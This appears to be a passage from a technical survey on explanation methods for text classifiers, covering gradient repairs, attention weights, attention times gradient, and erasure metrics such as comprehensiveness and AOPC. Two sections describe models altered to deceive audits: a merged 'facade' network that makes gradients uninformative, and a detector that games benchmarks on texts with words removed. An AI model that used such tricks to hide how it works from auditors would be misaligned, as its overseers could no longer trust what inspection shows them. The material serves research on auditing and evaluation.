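Most of the improvement comes from layer normalisation. On IMDB, treating only the attention weights as constant made the result slightly worse in the restoring test but better in the pruning test. Ordinary input times gradient was already far above random in the IMDB restoring test, which left the repair little room for improvement. The restoring test also tracks the correct class rather than the predicted one, and these differ for the 11.9% of IMDB reviews that the model misclassified.

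Scores can add up to the output without being faithful. A method that gave every token an equal share of the output would meet this condition without showing which tokens mattered. The repaired method also treats attention weights as constants, so it leaves out the influence a token has by changing them. If "not" works mainly by changing how much attention "good" receives, its score omits that effect.

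### Comparing the repair with leave-one-out

AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) is designed to include this influence by sending half of the score back through the attention weights. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared it with the constant-weight approach on BERT-base. Their reference was leave-one-out, which hides one token at a time and records the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated each method's scores with the leave-one-out scores, then averaged the correlations over the data set.

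Treating attention weights as constant raised the average correlation from AttnLRP's 0.22 to 0.52 on SST, which consists of single sentences, but only from 0.25 to 0.26 on IMDB, which consists of full reviews. On SST the benefit came mainly from the later layers. Constant weights in only the last six of the 12 layers gave 0.55, compared with 0.29 for only the first six. IMDB did not show this pattern, with corresponding values of 0.26 and 0.29.

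You et al. suggest that the tokens of long reviews may be more correlated with each other. If so, leave-one-out is a poor reference for those reviews, for the same reason that it failed in the example with "gorgeous" and "witty". Their removal test is consistent with this. It measures how much more of the model's output remains when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first than when the highest-scoring ones are, so a larger gap is better. On IMDB, where they removed tokens in blocks of 16, the gap was 6.75 with constant attention weights and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for the leave-one-out scores themselves. Scores that match the effect of removing single tokens are evidently not always the best guide to removing many.

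Integrated gradients did badly, with correlations of −0.05 on SST and 0.00 on IMDB. Its removal gap on IMDB was −0.72, meaning that removing its lowest-scoring blocks first did more damage than removing its highest-scoring ones first. This is a reason not to treat the method's mathematical guarantees as evidence of faithfulness, although the set-up may explain part of the result. You et al. normalised each text's scores to add up to 1. If they did this by dividing by the total, a negative total would reverse every sign. The total for integrated gradients is negative whenever the baseline gets a higher output than the text.

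AttnLRP's scores, like DeepLift's, depend on how a network carries out a calculation. In an example from You and colleagues, a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it first multiplies 2 by 3, AttnLRP's rule gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they get 12, 6 and 6. Treating internal quantities as constants can have the same drawback, because someone has to choose which factor of a product to hold constant. The study compared the two repairs with each other but did not include ordinary input times gradient, so it does not show how much either improves on the unrepaired method.

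### Predictions that survive on nonsense

Gradient scores can also change abruptly when the text changes slightly. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied this by removing the word with the lowest input-times-gradient score, rescoring the remaining words, and repeating while the prediction stayed the same. To find the shortest possible remainder, they also ran a wider search that could remove any of the few lowest-scoring words at each step.

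They used three tasks with paired inputs and shortened only one part of each pair: the question about a passage (SQuAD), the second sentence in a logical-inference pair (SNLI), or the question about an image (VQA). On average, 2.27, 1.50 and 2.30 words remained, respectively. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On 200 examples per task, people's scores fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD and from 76.1 to 40.6 on VQA when they saw the shortened text. Asked to choose between the shortened text and one with words removed at random, they showed little preference on most tasks.

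Feng and colleagues attribute this result mostly to the models rather than to gradient scores that identified the wrong words. The models were not trained to give low-confidence predictions on fragments. The paper reports that gradient scores selected the same words for removal as testing every word separately, so the linear approximation was not the cause.

The removal order probably contributed as well. Words that oppose the prediction have negative scores and are removed early, which can keep the confidence high while the text becomes meaningless. The remaining words are also the result of a search through many altered texts. They are enough to preserve the prediction, but they can be very different from what the model used in the original.

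The heat-maps shifted as words were removed. In one question, removing a single word that had seemed unimportant changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Feng and colleagues made this heat-map with leave-one-out, so the instability isn't limited to gradients. They attribute it to curvature, since removing a word can barely change the prediction but considerably change the gradients for the other words.

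To fix this, they trained the models further with an objective that favored uncertain predictions on the reduced texts. The average length of the reduced texts on SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and people's score on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have the same effect. Because the fix changes the model, it helps a developer who can retrain a classifier but not someone who has to explain an existing one.

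These results apply only partly to review classifiers. Feng and colleagues mention similar results for sentiment analysis on IMDB but give no figures, and the models in their main experiments predate BERT. A single remaining word can also be a sensible reason for a review's label, as "superb" is for a positive review, whereas "did" cannot identify a question about Tesla's spending.

### Models altered to give misleading gradients

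A developer can also make gradients misleading on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, considered a company that wants to pass an outside audit and controls the model being audited. Gradients can be manipulated this way because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(1000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1.

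Wang and colleagues trained a small second network, called a facade, to give every class nearly the same probability while having very large gradients at the first token. They added its output to a BERT-base classifier's. To hide the addition, they merged the two networks layer by layer into one that runs on the standard code for BERT-large. The merged model's predictions are determined by the original classifier, while its gradients come mostly from the facade.

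On SST-2, accuracy went from 92.7% to 92.8%, and 99% of predictions stayed the same. The share of sentences in which the first token had the highest absolute input-times-gradient score rose from 8.3% to 99.5%. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did not prevent this, and its share rose from 7.9% to 98.3%. For integrated gradients, the share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%.

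The sine example suggests why integrated gradients resisted manipulation. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the steep rises and falls cancel out, so the integral includes only the net change of at most 0.001. With many tokens, however, only the total has to be small, so individual tokens can still have large scores that offset each other. Wang and colleagues also managed to manipulate integrated gradients by first retraining the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the facade had less to outweigh. The first token then ranked highest under integrated gradients in 47.8% of sentences, and accuracy was 92.4%.

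They also trained a classifier to label biographies as surgeons' or physicians', using data chosen to give it a strong gender bias. After the merge, the first token had the highest gradient score in 97.4% of biographies, up from 5.75%, while accuracy fell only from 95.85% to 95.53%. An auditor looking for gendered words in the heatmaps would probably have missed the bias.

The facade needed its own training objective, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such misleading gradients. The unaltered SST-2 classifier ranked the first token highest in only 8.3% of sentences. But the experiment does prove that a model can predict accurately and still have uninformative gradients, which matters when its supplier has a reason to hide how it works. An auditor who suspects manipulation can delete the first token and run the model again. The merged model's predictions are almost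 the same as the original's, so the deletion should usually have little effect, which would contradict the heat-map.

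## Attention weights and attention times gradient

The classifier uses attention weights when it processes a review, so taking them as importance scores requires no gradients or approximation. But a weight doesn't reflect how the network built the representation it multiplies, or how the classifier uses that representation afterward. Multiplying the weight by its gradient accounts for this later use, and for a simple classifier we can derive exactly how well it does so.

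### How additive attention ranks a review

Serrano and Smith's networks use additive attention, which Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for machine translation. The layer computes a raw score s_i for each position and converts the scores into weights with a softmax:

s_i = a · tanh(W h_i + d)

α_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Training sets the matrix W and the vectors a and d, which are then the same for every review. A heat-map of the weights implies that position i mattered more than position j if α_i > α_j. All positions have the same denominator, so the weights rank them in the same order as the raw scores do.

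People still read the weights this way. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) adds such a layer to a recurrent network and presents it as improving interpretability. The formula in that paper leaves out the vector a, so s_i must be a single number between −1 and 1. No token can get more than e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of another, and in a review of 100 tokens the largest possible weight is 7%. A fairly even heat-map from this network might come from the formula rather than the review.

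### What the weight leaves out

The attention weights α_i do not depend on the class being explained. A classifier with five star ratings has five logits but only one set of attention weights, so the heat-map is the same for every rating. Like gradient lengths, the weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers a logit. If a review calls the acting superb and the plot dull, "superb" and "dull" can both get high weights.

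*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) compares explanations of a sentence containing the words "questionable" and "popular". All the methods compared give "questionable" a high score, but only input times gradient and LIME mark its contribution as negative. Only the attention weights rank "popular" first.

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation scores have the right sign. They removed or masked the item with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction changed in the direction the sign implied. If an item had a positive score but removing it made the model more confident, they counted a violation. They ran the test on recurrent and convolutional classifiers, including some trained on five-star Yelp reviews,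 and on models that answer questions about images. Raw attention weights were among the worst methods, and attention times gradient had far fewer violations. The test covers only the top-scoring item, so a method can pass it and still rank the other items badly.

There is also a theoretical argument for attention: training adjusts the attention layer and the embeddings together, so the layer could learn to put weight on the words that predict the label. Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, proved a version of this for a network with one attention layer directly over the embeddings. They assume that each text contains exactly one token that occurs only with that text's label, and that every other token occurs equally often with both labels. If training settles on a stable direction, the attention weights come to favour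 the predictive tokens, and under a further condition they favour no others.

Even for the two texts "good film" and "bad film", which satisfy the theorem's assumption about the data, the bound requires more than 10⁴⁴ numbers per embedding. However, plots for a two-layer attention model trained on IMDB and Yelp show a similar pattern, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the bound. A more important limit is that the theorem assumes texts never contain conflicting evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "dull", attention that has learned to find predictive words will find both, but it won't show which one supports the label.

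The other gap lies before the attention layer. Each weight applies to a contextualised representation, but people treat it as if it applied to the word at that position. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured how much this matters on two-class IMDB. They correlated the attention weights with gradient lengths and with leave-one-out scores, computing each measure first for the embeddings and then for the representations that the attention layer combines. The figures below are Kendall correlations, which compare two rankings and range from −1 to 1.

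| Network and attention | Gradient, words | Gradient, representations | Leave-one-out, words | Leave-one-out, representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

In the recurrent network, attention is a fairly good guide to which representations matter but a poor guide to which words matter. However, part of the 0.77 arises because each representation is multiplied by its weight in the sum, which makes its gradient roughly proportional to that weight.

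Sparsemax replaces the softmax and can set weights to exactly zero, which some researchers had hoped would make attention easier to interpret. In the recurrent network, it raised the correlations with the representations to 0.98 and lowered those with the words. The heat-map had fewer highlighted positions, but each position still contained information from many words. Meister and colleagues estimated how many by measuring how evenly the words influence a representation, on a scale from 0 (only one word has influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). The recurrent softmax network averaged 0.71 on IMDB. For a review of 247 tokens, that corresponds to equal influence from about 50 of them.

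### Deriving the product

The gap after the attention layer is easier to close. Suppose the layer's output goes straight into a linear classifier, as in Serrano and Smith's networks and the ones in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). The logit of one class is then

z = w · Σ_i α_i h_i + b = Σ_i α_i (w · h_i) + b

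With the representations and the other weights held fixed, the attention gradient is

g_i = ∂z/∂α_i = w · h_i

It has a simple meaning here. If item i got all the attention, the logit would be g_i + b, so g_i is the item's own vote for the class. The actual logit, apart from b, is the average of the votes weighted by attention. Multiplying each vote by its weight and adding up the products gives

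Σ_i α_i g_i = z − b

The items' products therefore sum exactly to the logit. They can be positive or negative, and they differ between classes because each class has its own w.

Erasure at the attention layer can mean two things. If we set α_i to zero and leave the other weights alone, the logit falls by exactly α_i g_i. But the remaining weights then add up to less than 1, which never happens in training. Serrano and Smith therefore renormalise, dividing the remaining weights by 1 − α_i so that they add up to 1 again. The new logit is

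z′ = b + (z − b − α_i g_i) / (1 − α_i)

and subtracting it from z gives the drop

z − z′ = α_i (g_i − (z − b)) / (1 − α_i)

This differs from the product in two ways. The division by 1 − α_i has little effect in a long review where each weight is small. The subtraction of z − b matters more. Renormalising spreads the removed item's weight over the others, so removal lowers the logit only if the item's vote was above the average. An item that weakly supports the class can therefore reduce the logit, because it takes weight from items with stronger votes.

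### A worked example

Suppose a hierarchical network classifies a three-sentence film review as positive. The first sentence says when the reviewer saw the film, the second praises the acting, and the third calls it the best film of the year. The table gives invented weights and gradients for the positive logit, which is 0.56 + b.

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
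| Attention weight α | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Attention gradient g | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Product αg | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Drop after erasure | −0.69 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 2, 3, 1 |

The first sentence receives the most attention, 60%, but removing it raises the logit by 0.69 because its share goes to the two sentences with real praise. The gradient wrongly ranks the third sentence first. That sentence raises the logit most per unit of attention, but it receives only a tenth of the attention, so it contributes less than the second.

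The product ranks the sentences in the right order, but its scores have the wrong sizes, and the first sentence's score also has the wrong sign. The product gives this sentence a small positive score because its vote of 0.1 is above zero, while erasure gives it a large negative score because 0.1 is below the average of 0.56. The two signs disagree whenever g_i lies between 0 and z − b.

The products can also be in the wrong order. Adding 5 to every g_i and subtracting 5 from b leaves the logit unchanged for every review, because the weights add up to 1, so the erasure drops don't change either. But the products become 3.06, 1.80 and 0.70, which is the same order as the attention weights. Two classifiers can therefore make identical predictions but have different product rankings, depending on whether a constant is in the representations or in the bias.

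Something close to this could happen in practice if a recurrent encoder makes all the representations alike. The votes are then nearly equal, the products are nearly proportional to the attention weights, and removing any one item changes very little. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 finding by Mohankumar and colleagues that similar hidden states limit what attention can explain in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The formula for the drop uses the same weights and gradients to give the exact effect of removing one item.

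For a set of items, let A be their total attention and P the sum of their products. Removing the whole set lowers the logit by

(P − A(z − b)) / (1 − A)

For the second and third sentences together, this gives 0.46, but their separate drops add up to only 0.35. Each removal changes the average that the next item is compared with, so a ranking computed once on the full review may not be the best order for removing several items.

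### When the output is a probability

Serrano and Smith did not use the logit. They took the gradient of the top class's probability, which for class c is

∂p_c/∂α_i = p_c (g_ic − Σ_k p_k g_ik)

Here g_ik is item i's vote for class k. As with embedding gradients, the bracketed term is the item's vote for the predicted class minus the probability-weighted average of its votes for all classes.

Using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit can change the ranking when there are five star ratings. Suppose a model gives a restaurant review a probability of 0.6 for 4 stars and 0.4 for 5. One sentence, about delicious food, has a vote of 2 for both ratings. Another, about slightly slow service, has a vote of 1 for 4 stars and 0 for 5. The gradient of the 4-star logit is 2 for the food sentence and 1 for the service sentence. The gradient of the 4-star probability is 0.6 × (2 − 2) =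 0 for the food sentence and 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24 for the service sentence. The food sentence explains why the rating is high, while the service sentence explains why it is 4 and not 5. The probability is better suited to a test that counts changed predictions, because that test depends on why the model chose one rating over another.

The drawback is that the products no longer add up to the quantity they explain. Serrano and Smith sorted both the gradients and the products from highest to lowest, so items that count against the prediction come last. They included these rankings to test whether another order could change a decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention weight, and it often could.

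### Attention, gradients and perturbation in one formula

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for attention weights, embedding gradients and erasure in a single network. The formulas overlap, so the three methods are not entirely separate sources of evidence. The network adds position vectors to word embeddings, passes them through one attention layer with several heads, and averages the heads' outputs. A positive output means a positive review. The network has no biases, no skip connections (which carry a representation around a layer unchanged) and no other non-linear steps.

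In each head, the embedding e_t of token t determines both its raw attention score s_t and its vote g_t, and both are linear in e_t. For a network with one head, the gradient of the output z with respect to the embedding is

∇z = α_t A + α_t (g_t − z) B

The vectors A and B are the same for every token. A is the direction in embedding space that raises a token's vote, and B is the direction that raises its attention score. The first term is the effect of changing the token's vote, and the second is the effect of changing how much attention it gets. The factor α_t (g_t − z) is the numerator of the erasure drop when b is zero. With several heads, the gradient is the average of one such expression per head. This result is exact for any text.

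If a token's vote is close to the average, the second term vanishes and the gradient is α_t A. Ranking tokens by the length of this gradient then gives the same order as ranking them by attention. Lopardo and colleagues cite this dependence on α as a reason attention and gradient scores correlate, but caution that it may not hold in deeper models. Because the gradient contains the attention weight as a factor, agreement between the two is weak support for either.

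Input times gradient is more informative. Taking the dot product with e_t turns A into g_t and B into s_t:

x∇x = α_t g_t + α_t (g_t − z) s_t

The first term is attention times gradient. The second corrects for the token's influence on the attention weights, and is the reason input-times-gradient scores don't add up to the output. Ali and colleagues' repair removes this second term by holding the attention weights constant in the backward pass, so in this network the repaired x∇x and α∇α are the same score.

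The third formula concerns LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records how the output changes and fits a linear model to the results. Each word's coefficient is its score. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues arrive at

score_t ≈ 1.5 × (α_t g_t − α′_t g′_t)

where α′_t and g′_t are the weight and vote of the placeholder at the same position. Up to a constant factor, this is attention times gradient for the word minus the same product for the placeholder.

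The derivation requires many more assumptions than the one for the gradient. LIME must draw many samples, use weak regularisation and count all samples about equally. The review must not repeat any words, and it must be long but still much shorter than the model's maximum length, with padding in the remaining positions. The exponentials of the attention scores must also stay between two fixed bounds, so every weight shrinks towards zero as the maximum length grows. This excludes a head that gives one word 60% of its attention however long the input is, even though attention looks most like an explanation in that case.

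Even under these assumptions, the formula seems incomplete. Suppose every word and the placeholder have a vote of 1. The output is then always 1, whatever LIME removes, so every word should get a score of 0. The formula gives 1.5 × (α_t − α′_t), which is zero only if the word and the placeholder get equal attention. The proof bounds the error for each token separately, but the errors can add up over all positions to something as large as the scores. The formula again omits the comparison with the average, since replacing a single word lowers the output by approximately α_t (g_t − z) − α′_t (g′_t − z).

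The formula fit well on a 99-token IMDB review, even though the review repeated some words. Over the whole test set, the average distance between predicted and actual scores was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores usually are.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods give more useful information than attention weights, mainly because they include the final linear layer. Their argument is convincing for a one-layer network, where the final layer can cancel or reverse a token's contribution without changing its attention weight. They give little evidence for deeper networks. Using a six-layer, six-head classifier that reached 82.22% accuracy on IMDB, they compared LIME with the first layer's average attention on one negative review. Attention had a correlation of −0.424 with signed LIME scores and 0.672 with absolute ones. On that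 review, attention gave some indication of how much a word mattered, but not of whether it pushed the prediction toward positive or negative.

### Where the product still fails

The product is a local estimate unless the output is linear in the attention weights, which is true of a linear classifier's logit but not of its probability. Suppose a two-class model has a logit difference of 4, and one item's product for that difference is 3. The positive probability is 0.982, and attention times gradient for the probability is 0.053. Setting the item's weight to zero, without renormalising, reduces the difference to 1 and the probability to 0.731, a drop of 0.251, which is almost five times the estimate. As with embedding gradients, saturation in the softmax doesn't change the ranking of items in a two-class model, but a saturated unit in a layer after the attention layer can hide the effect of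 some items and not others.

The product also measures only what passes through the chosen attention layer. In a hierarchical network, a sentence-level score doesn't show which words in the sentence mattered. In a transformer, skip connections carry information around each attention layer, and the products from many layers and heads must be combined. Like Ali and colleagues' repair, the attention gradient takes the weights as given, so the product leaves out a token's influence on those weights.

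Multiplying attention weights by votes does not account for the mixing of tokens before the attention layer. Suppose that in the text "superb film", "superb" on its own has a vote of 3 and "film" a vote of 0. If the encoder makes each representation an equal mixture of the two words, both positions have a vote of 1.5. With attention weights of 0.2 for the first position and 0.8 for the second, the products are 0.3 and 1.2. They add up to the logit of 1.5 (with b equal to zero) and would exactly predict the results of an erasure test without renormalisation. But a heat map would show "film" as four times as important as "superb", although the whole 1.5 comes from "superb".

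Serrano and Smith erased representations rather than words to isolate the attention layer from the encoder. They describe this as the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet. If a word such as "superb" is deleted from the text instead, the encoder runs again and every representation changes. A method that predicts the effect of erasing representations well may therefore do badly at predicting the effect of deleting words.

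## Measuring faithfulness by removing words

If a ranking is faithful, the top-ranked words are the ones the model relied on. Removing them should change the prediction after a few deletions, and keeping only them should preserve it. All erasure tests build on these two expectations, but they differ in what and how much they remove, and in whether they record the predicted class or its probability.

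### Erasing attention weights or erasing words

Serrano and Smith erase attention weights after the encoder has processed the full review, which tests whether a ranking identifies which inputs to the attention layer matter to the prediction. To test whether it identifies the important words instead, researchers can delete or mask words and rerun the whole model.

If a recurrent encoder has spread the information from "superb" over many positions, zeroing the attention weight at one position leaves the information at the others, and the prediction may well stay the same. If the label changes only after many weights are zeroed, the ranking may therefore be poor, or the encoder may spread information widely.

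### Counting removals until the label changes

Serrano and Smith remove items from the top of the ranking downwards until the predicted class changes. If this happens at the k-th of n items, the score is

fraction removed = k / n

and lower is better. A label that changes after five of 20 sentences gives 0.25.

Ideally, k would be the size of the smallest set whose removal changes the label. Finding that set requires trying every subset, and 20 sentences have over a million subsets. Serrano and Smith instead compare rankings. If following a second ranking often changes the label with fewer removals, the first ranking often does not give the smallest set. The second may also be far from the smallest set, so the test is better at detecting poor rankings than at confirming good ones.

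After removing the last item, Serrano and Smith give the classifier a vector of zeros, which always produces the same class. A review that the model had already put in that class may therefore keep its label throughout. They exclude reviews whose label never changes, as well as texts with only one item, which can be ranked in only one way.

Counting decision flips ignores how far the probability moves. In a two-class model, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.95 to 0.51 counts as no change, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) uses a slightly different flip measure for language models. It removes 5% of the tokens at a time and tracks the flip probability over 20 steps, so a ranking scores well if labels change early.

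### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven data sets in which people marked the evidence for each label, proposed two measures based on probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full review x, and let r be the top-ranked tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

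High comprehensiveness is good. Sufficiency in this form is a loss, so low values are good, but many later papers reverse the scale so that high values are good. Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness, for example, is negative if the model becomes more confident when the supposedly most important words are removed.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a positive probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.60 when the top fifth of the tokens is removed, and to 0.90 when only those tokens are kept, so comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.05.

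Whether 0.35 is a large fall depends on how far the probability could have fallen. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use the model's output for an empty input as the reference point. Apart from a step that clips the results to between 0 and 1, their formulas simplify to

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(x) − p(x without r)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

normalised sufficiency = (p(r alone) − p(empty)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

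and higher is better for both. If the empty input gets 0.50, the full text adds 0.45 to the probability. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78, and normalised sufficiency is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89. In other words, removing the top fifth takes away 78% of what the text added, and the top fifth alone provides 89% of it. The two shares add up to more than 1 because the evidence overlaps.

Carton and colleagues show why a model's prediction on empty input matters, using a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The model predicts "no attack" when it gets no text. An explanation that highlights nothing is then perfectly sufficient for that label and has a comprehensiveness of zero, but these scores reflect the model's default prediction rather than the quality of the explanation.

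The same can happen with a very unbalanced set of reviews. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.93 for an empty input and 0.95 for a review, any few words will look sufficient. Normalising corrects for this but makes the score unstable, because a fall of 0.01 is half the difference between the two probabilities and so counts as 0.5. If the empty input gets a higher probability than the review, the clipped denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Carton and colleagues empty the input by deleting the tokens, while Chrysostomou and Aletras replace them with zero embeddings, and a model may respond differently to each.

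### Averages over several removal rates

Removing a fifth of the tokens is an arbitrary choice, so most studies average over several rates. The result is called the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If r_k is the set of top-ranked tokens at the k-th of K rates, then

AOPC = (1/K) Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without r_k)]

Papers use different rates, which makes their numbers hard to compare. DeYoung and colleagues use 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and Chrysostomou and Aletras use 2, 10, 20 and 50%. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) masks 10% to 90% in steps of ten. Suppose that for the film review above, the probability falls by 0.02 at 1%, 0.04 at 2%, 0.12 at 5%, 0.22 at 10%, 0.35 at 20%, 0.40 at 30%, 0.43 at 40%, 0.44 at 50% and 0.45 from 60% on. The average fall is then 0.23 at DeYoung and colleagues' rates, 0.26 at Chrysostomou and Aletras's, and 0.40 at those in *PR-XAI*, although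 the ranking and the model are the same.

Azarkhalili and colleagues also mask the lowest-ranked tokens, where a smaller fall is better. Masking the bottom 80% leaves only the top 20%, so this is the same test as sufficiency.

They report a log-odds score as well, averaged over N reviews:

log-odds = (1/N) Σ_i log [p(masked x_i) / p(x_i)]

The log-odds score compares probabilities rather than odds, despite its name. When the top-ranked tokens are masked, a more negative score is better. For the film review with its top fifth of tokens masked, the score is log(0.60 / 0.95) = −0.46. Unlike comprehensiveness, the score has no lower limit. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.01 gives −4.55 and a fall to 0.0001 gives −9.16, while comprehensiveness differs by only 0.01 between the two. A few reviews on which the model confidently reverses its prediction can therefore dominate the average.

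### Why scores from different models don't compare

Even a perfect explanation can get a mediocre AOPC. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two linear models that each add up the contributions of four inputs. The contributions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Removing the inputs one by one in the correct order gives an average fall, or AOPC, of 0.75 in the first model and 0.90 in the second. The second model scores better only because it relies mostly on one input.

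Edin and colleagues tested how much this matters for real classifiers by trying every possible removal order on Yelp reviews of up to 12 tokens. The best achievable score was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. They propose rescaling each score so that the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1, using an approximate search to find these orders for longer texts.

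Rescaling often changed which models seemed to have more faithful explanations, but it barely changed how the explanation methods ranked within a model. For comprehensiveness, the Kendall correlation between the methods' original and rescaled results was 0.99 on IMDB and 0.97 on the longer Yelp reviews. Ordinary AOPC is therefore good enough for comparing attention with gradients on one classifier, but not for deciding whether BERT is easier to explain than a recurrent network.

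### The random baseline

A random ranking also scores above zero, because removing half the words at random removes some of the evidence. On ERASER's film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.142 for simple gradients and 0.129 for attention. Random rankings, averaged over ten runs, scored 0.058, which is more than 40% of either score, without using any information about the model.

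The random baseline can also change from one data set to another. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained BERT on Yelp and explained its predictions with DeepLift. Normalised comprehensiveness was 0.16 on Yelp reviews against a random score of 0.12, 0.21 against 0.17 on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and 0.23 against 0.19 on IMDB reviews. DeepLift's lead was 0.04 each time, so its higher scores on the two unfamiliar data sets don't show that its explanations were more faithful there.

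When a model trained on Amazon's musical instrument reviews classified grocery reviews, random rankings got a comprehensiveness of 0.27, better than attention (0.22) and DeepLift (0.25). Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats the random baseline. This test is easy to pass, since a dictionary of opinion words would probably pass it for many review classifiers without any access to the model.

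### Why agreement between methods proves little

Some researchers instead check whether attention and gradients rank the words alike. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) traces this practice to Jain and Wallace, who argued in 2019 that attention was not an explanation, partly because it correlated weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

Agreement between two explanation methods is weak evidence that either is faithful, because both can make the same mistake. Plain gradients and leave-one-out did so when a saturated unit hid the effect of "gorgeous" and "witty". Two methods can also agree because their formulas overlap, as the formulas for attention weights and embedding gradients do in Lopardo and colleagues' network. If two methods rank the words differently, at least one ranking is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which one.

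Neely and colleagues compared six explanation methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On IMDB, attention combined across the layers had Kendall correlations of only 0.13 to 0.25 with the other five methods. Those five mostly disagreed with each other too, so nearly every method would fail a test based on agreement. LIME and DeepLift, for example, had a correlation of just 0.07. The clear exceptions were pairs in which one method builds on the other, such as integrated gradients and a variant called Grad-SHAP, which had a correlation of 0.55.

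In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation is an objective test only if the true ranking is known, as it can be in tests with planted words. They suggest having people judge whether explanations match their intuition for a particular use, but that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Reviews with words missing

The main objection to erasure is that the probability may fall because a review with missing words is unlike the training data, not because it has lost evidence.

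Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make a more careful version of this argument. They accept that, for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the fall. But they argue that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and training does little to determine how the model responds to text with words removed. That response therefore depends partly on chance factors such as the random starting weights. In their example, a BERT model is trained to classify single words. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in the training examples, yet every explanation depends on the model's output for it.

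Some ways of removing words disturb the model more than others. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens and measured how much accuracy fell. Replacing tokens with the mask token, or blocking attention to them, generally reduced accuracy the least. On SST-2, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of replacement also strongly affects which explanation method scores best. This is unsurprising, since input times gradient estimates the effect of zeroing an embedding and should have an advantage in a test that zeroes embeddings.

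As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its tokens removed, so that the model would be familiar with such texts. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the explanation scores changed a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 to 36 points. Still, LIME beat integrated gradients on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all five data sets of the main comparison, with and without the extra training. The unfamiliar inputs distorted the size of the scores more than the order of these two methods, though none of the five sets consisted of reviews. The extra training also produces a different model, so it can't correct the explanation scores of an existing one.

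A developer can exploit this problem to raise scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a detector to a film review classifier. When the detector recognises a text with words removed, the classifier outputs whatever probability gives the best score. Predictions on normal reviews stayed the same, but the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.18 to 0.89. The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME got on the unaltered classifier.

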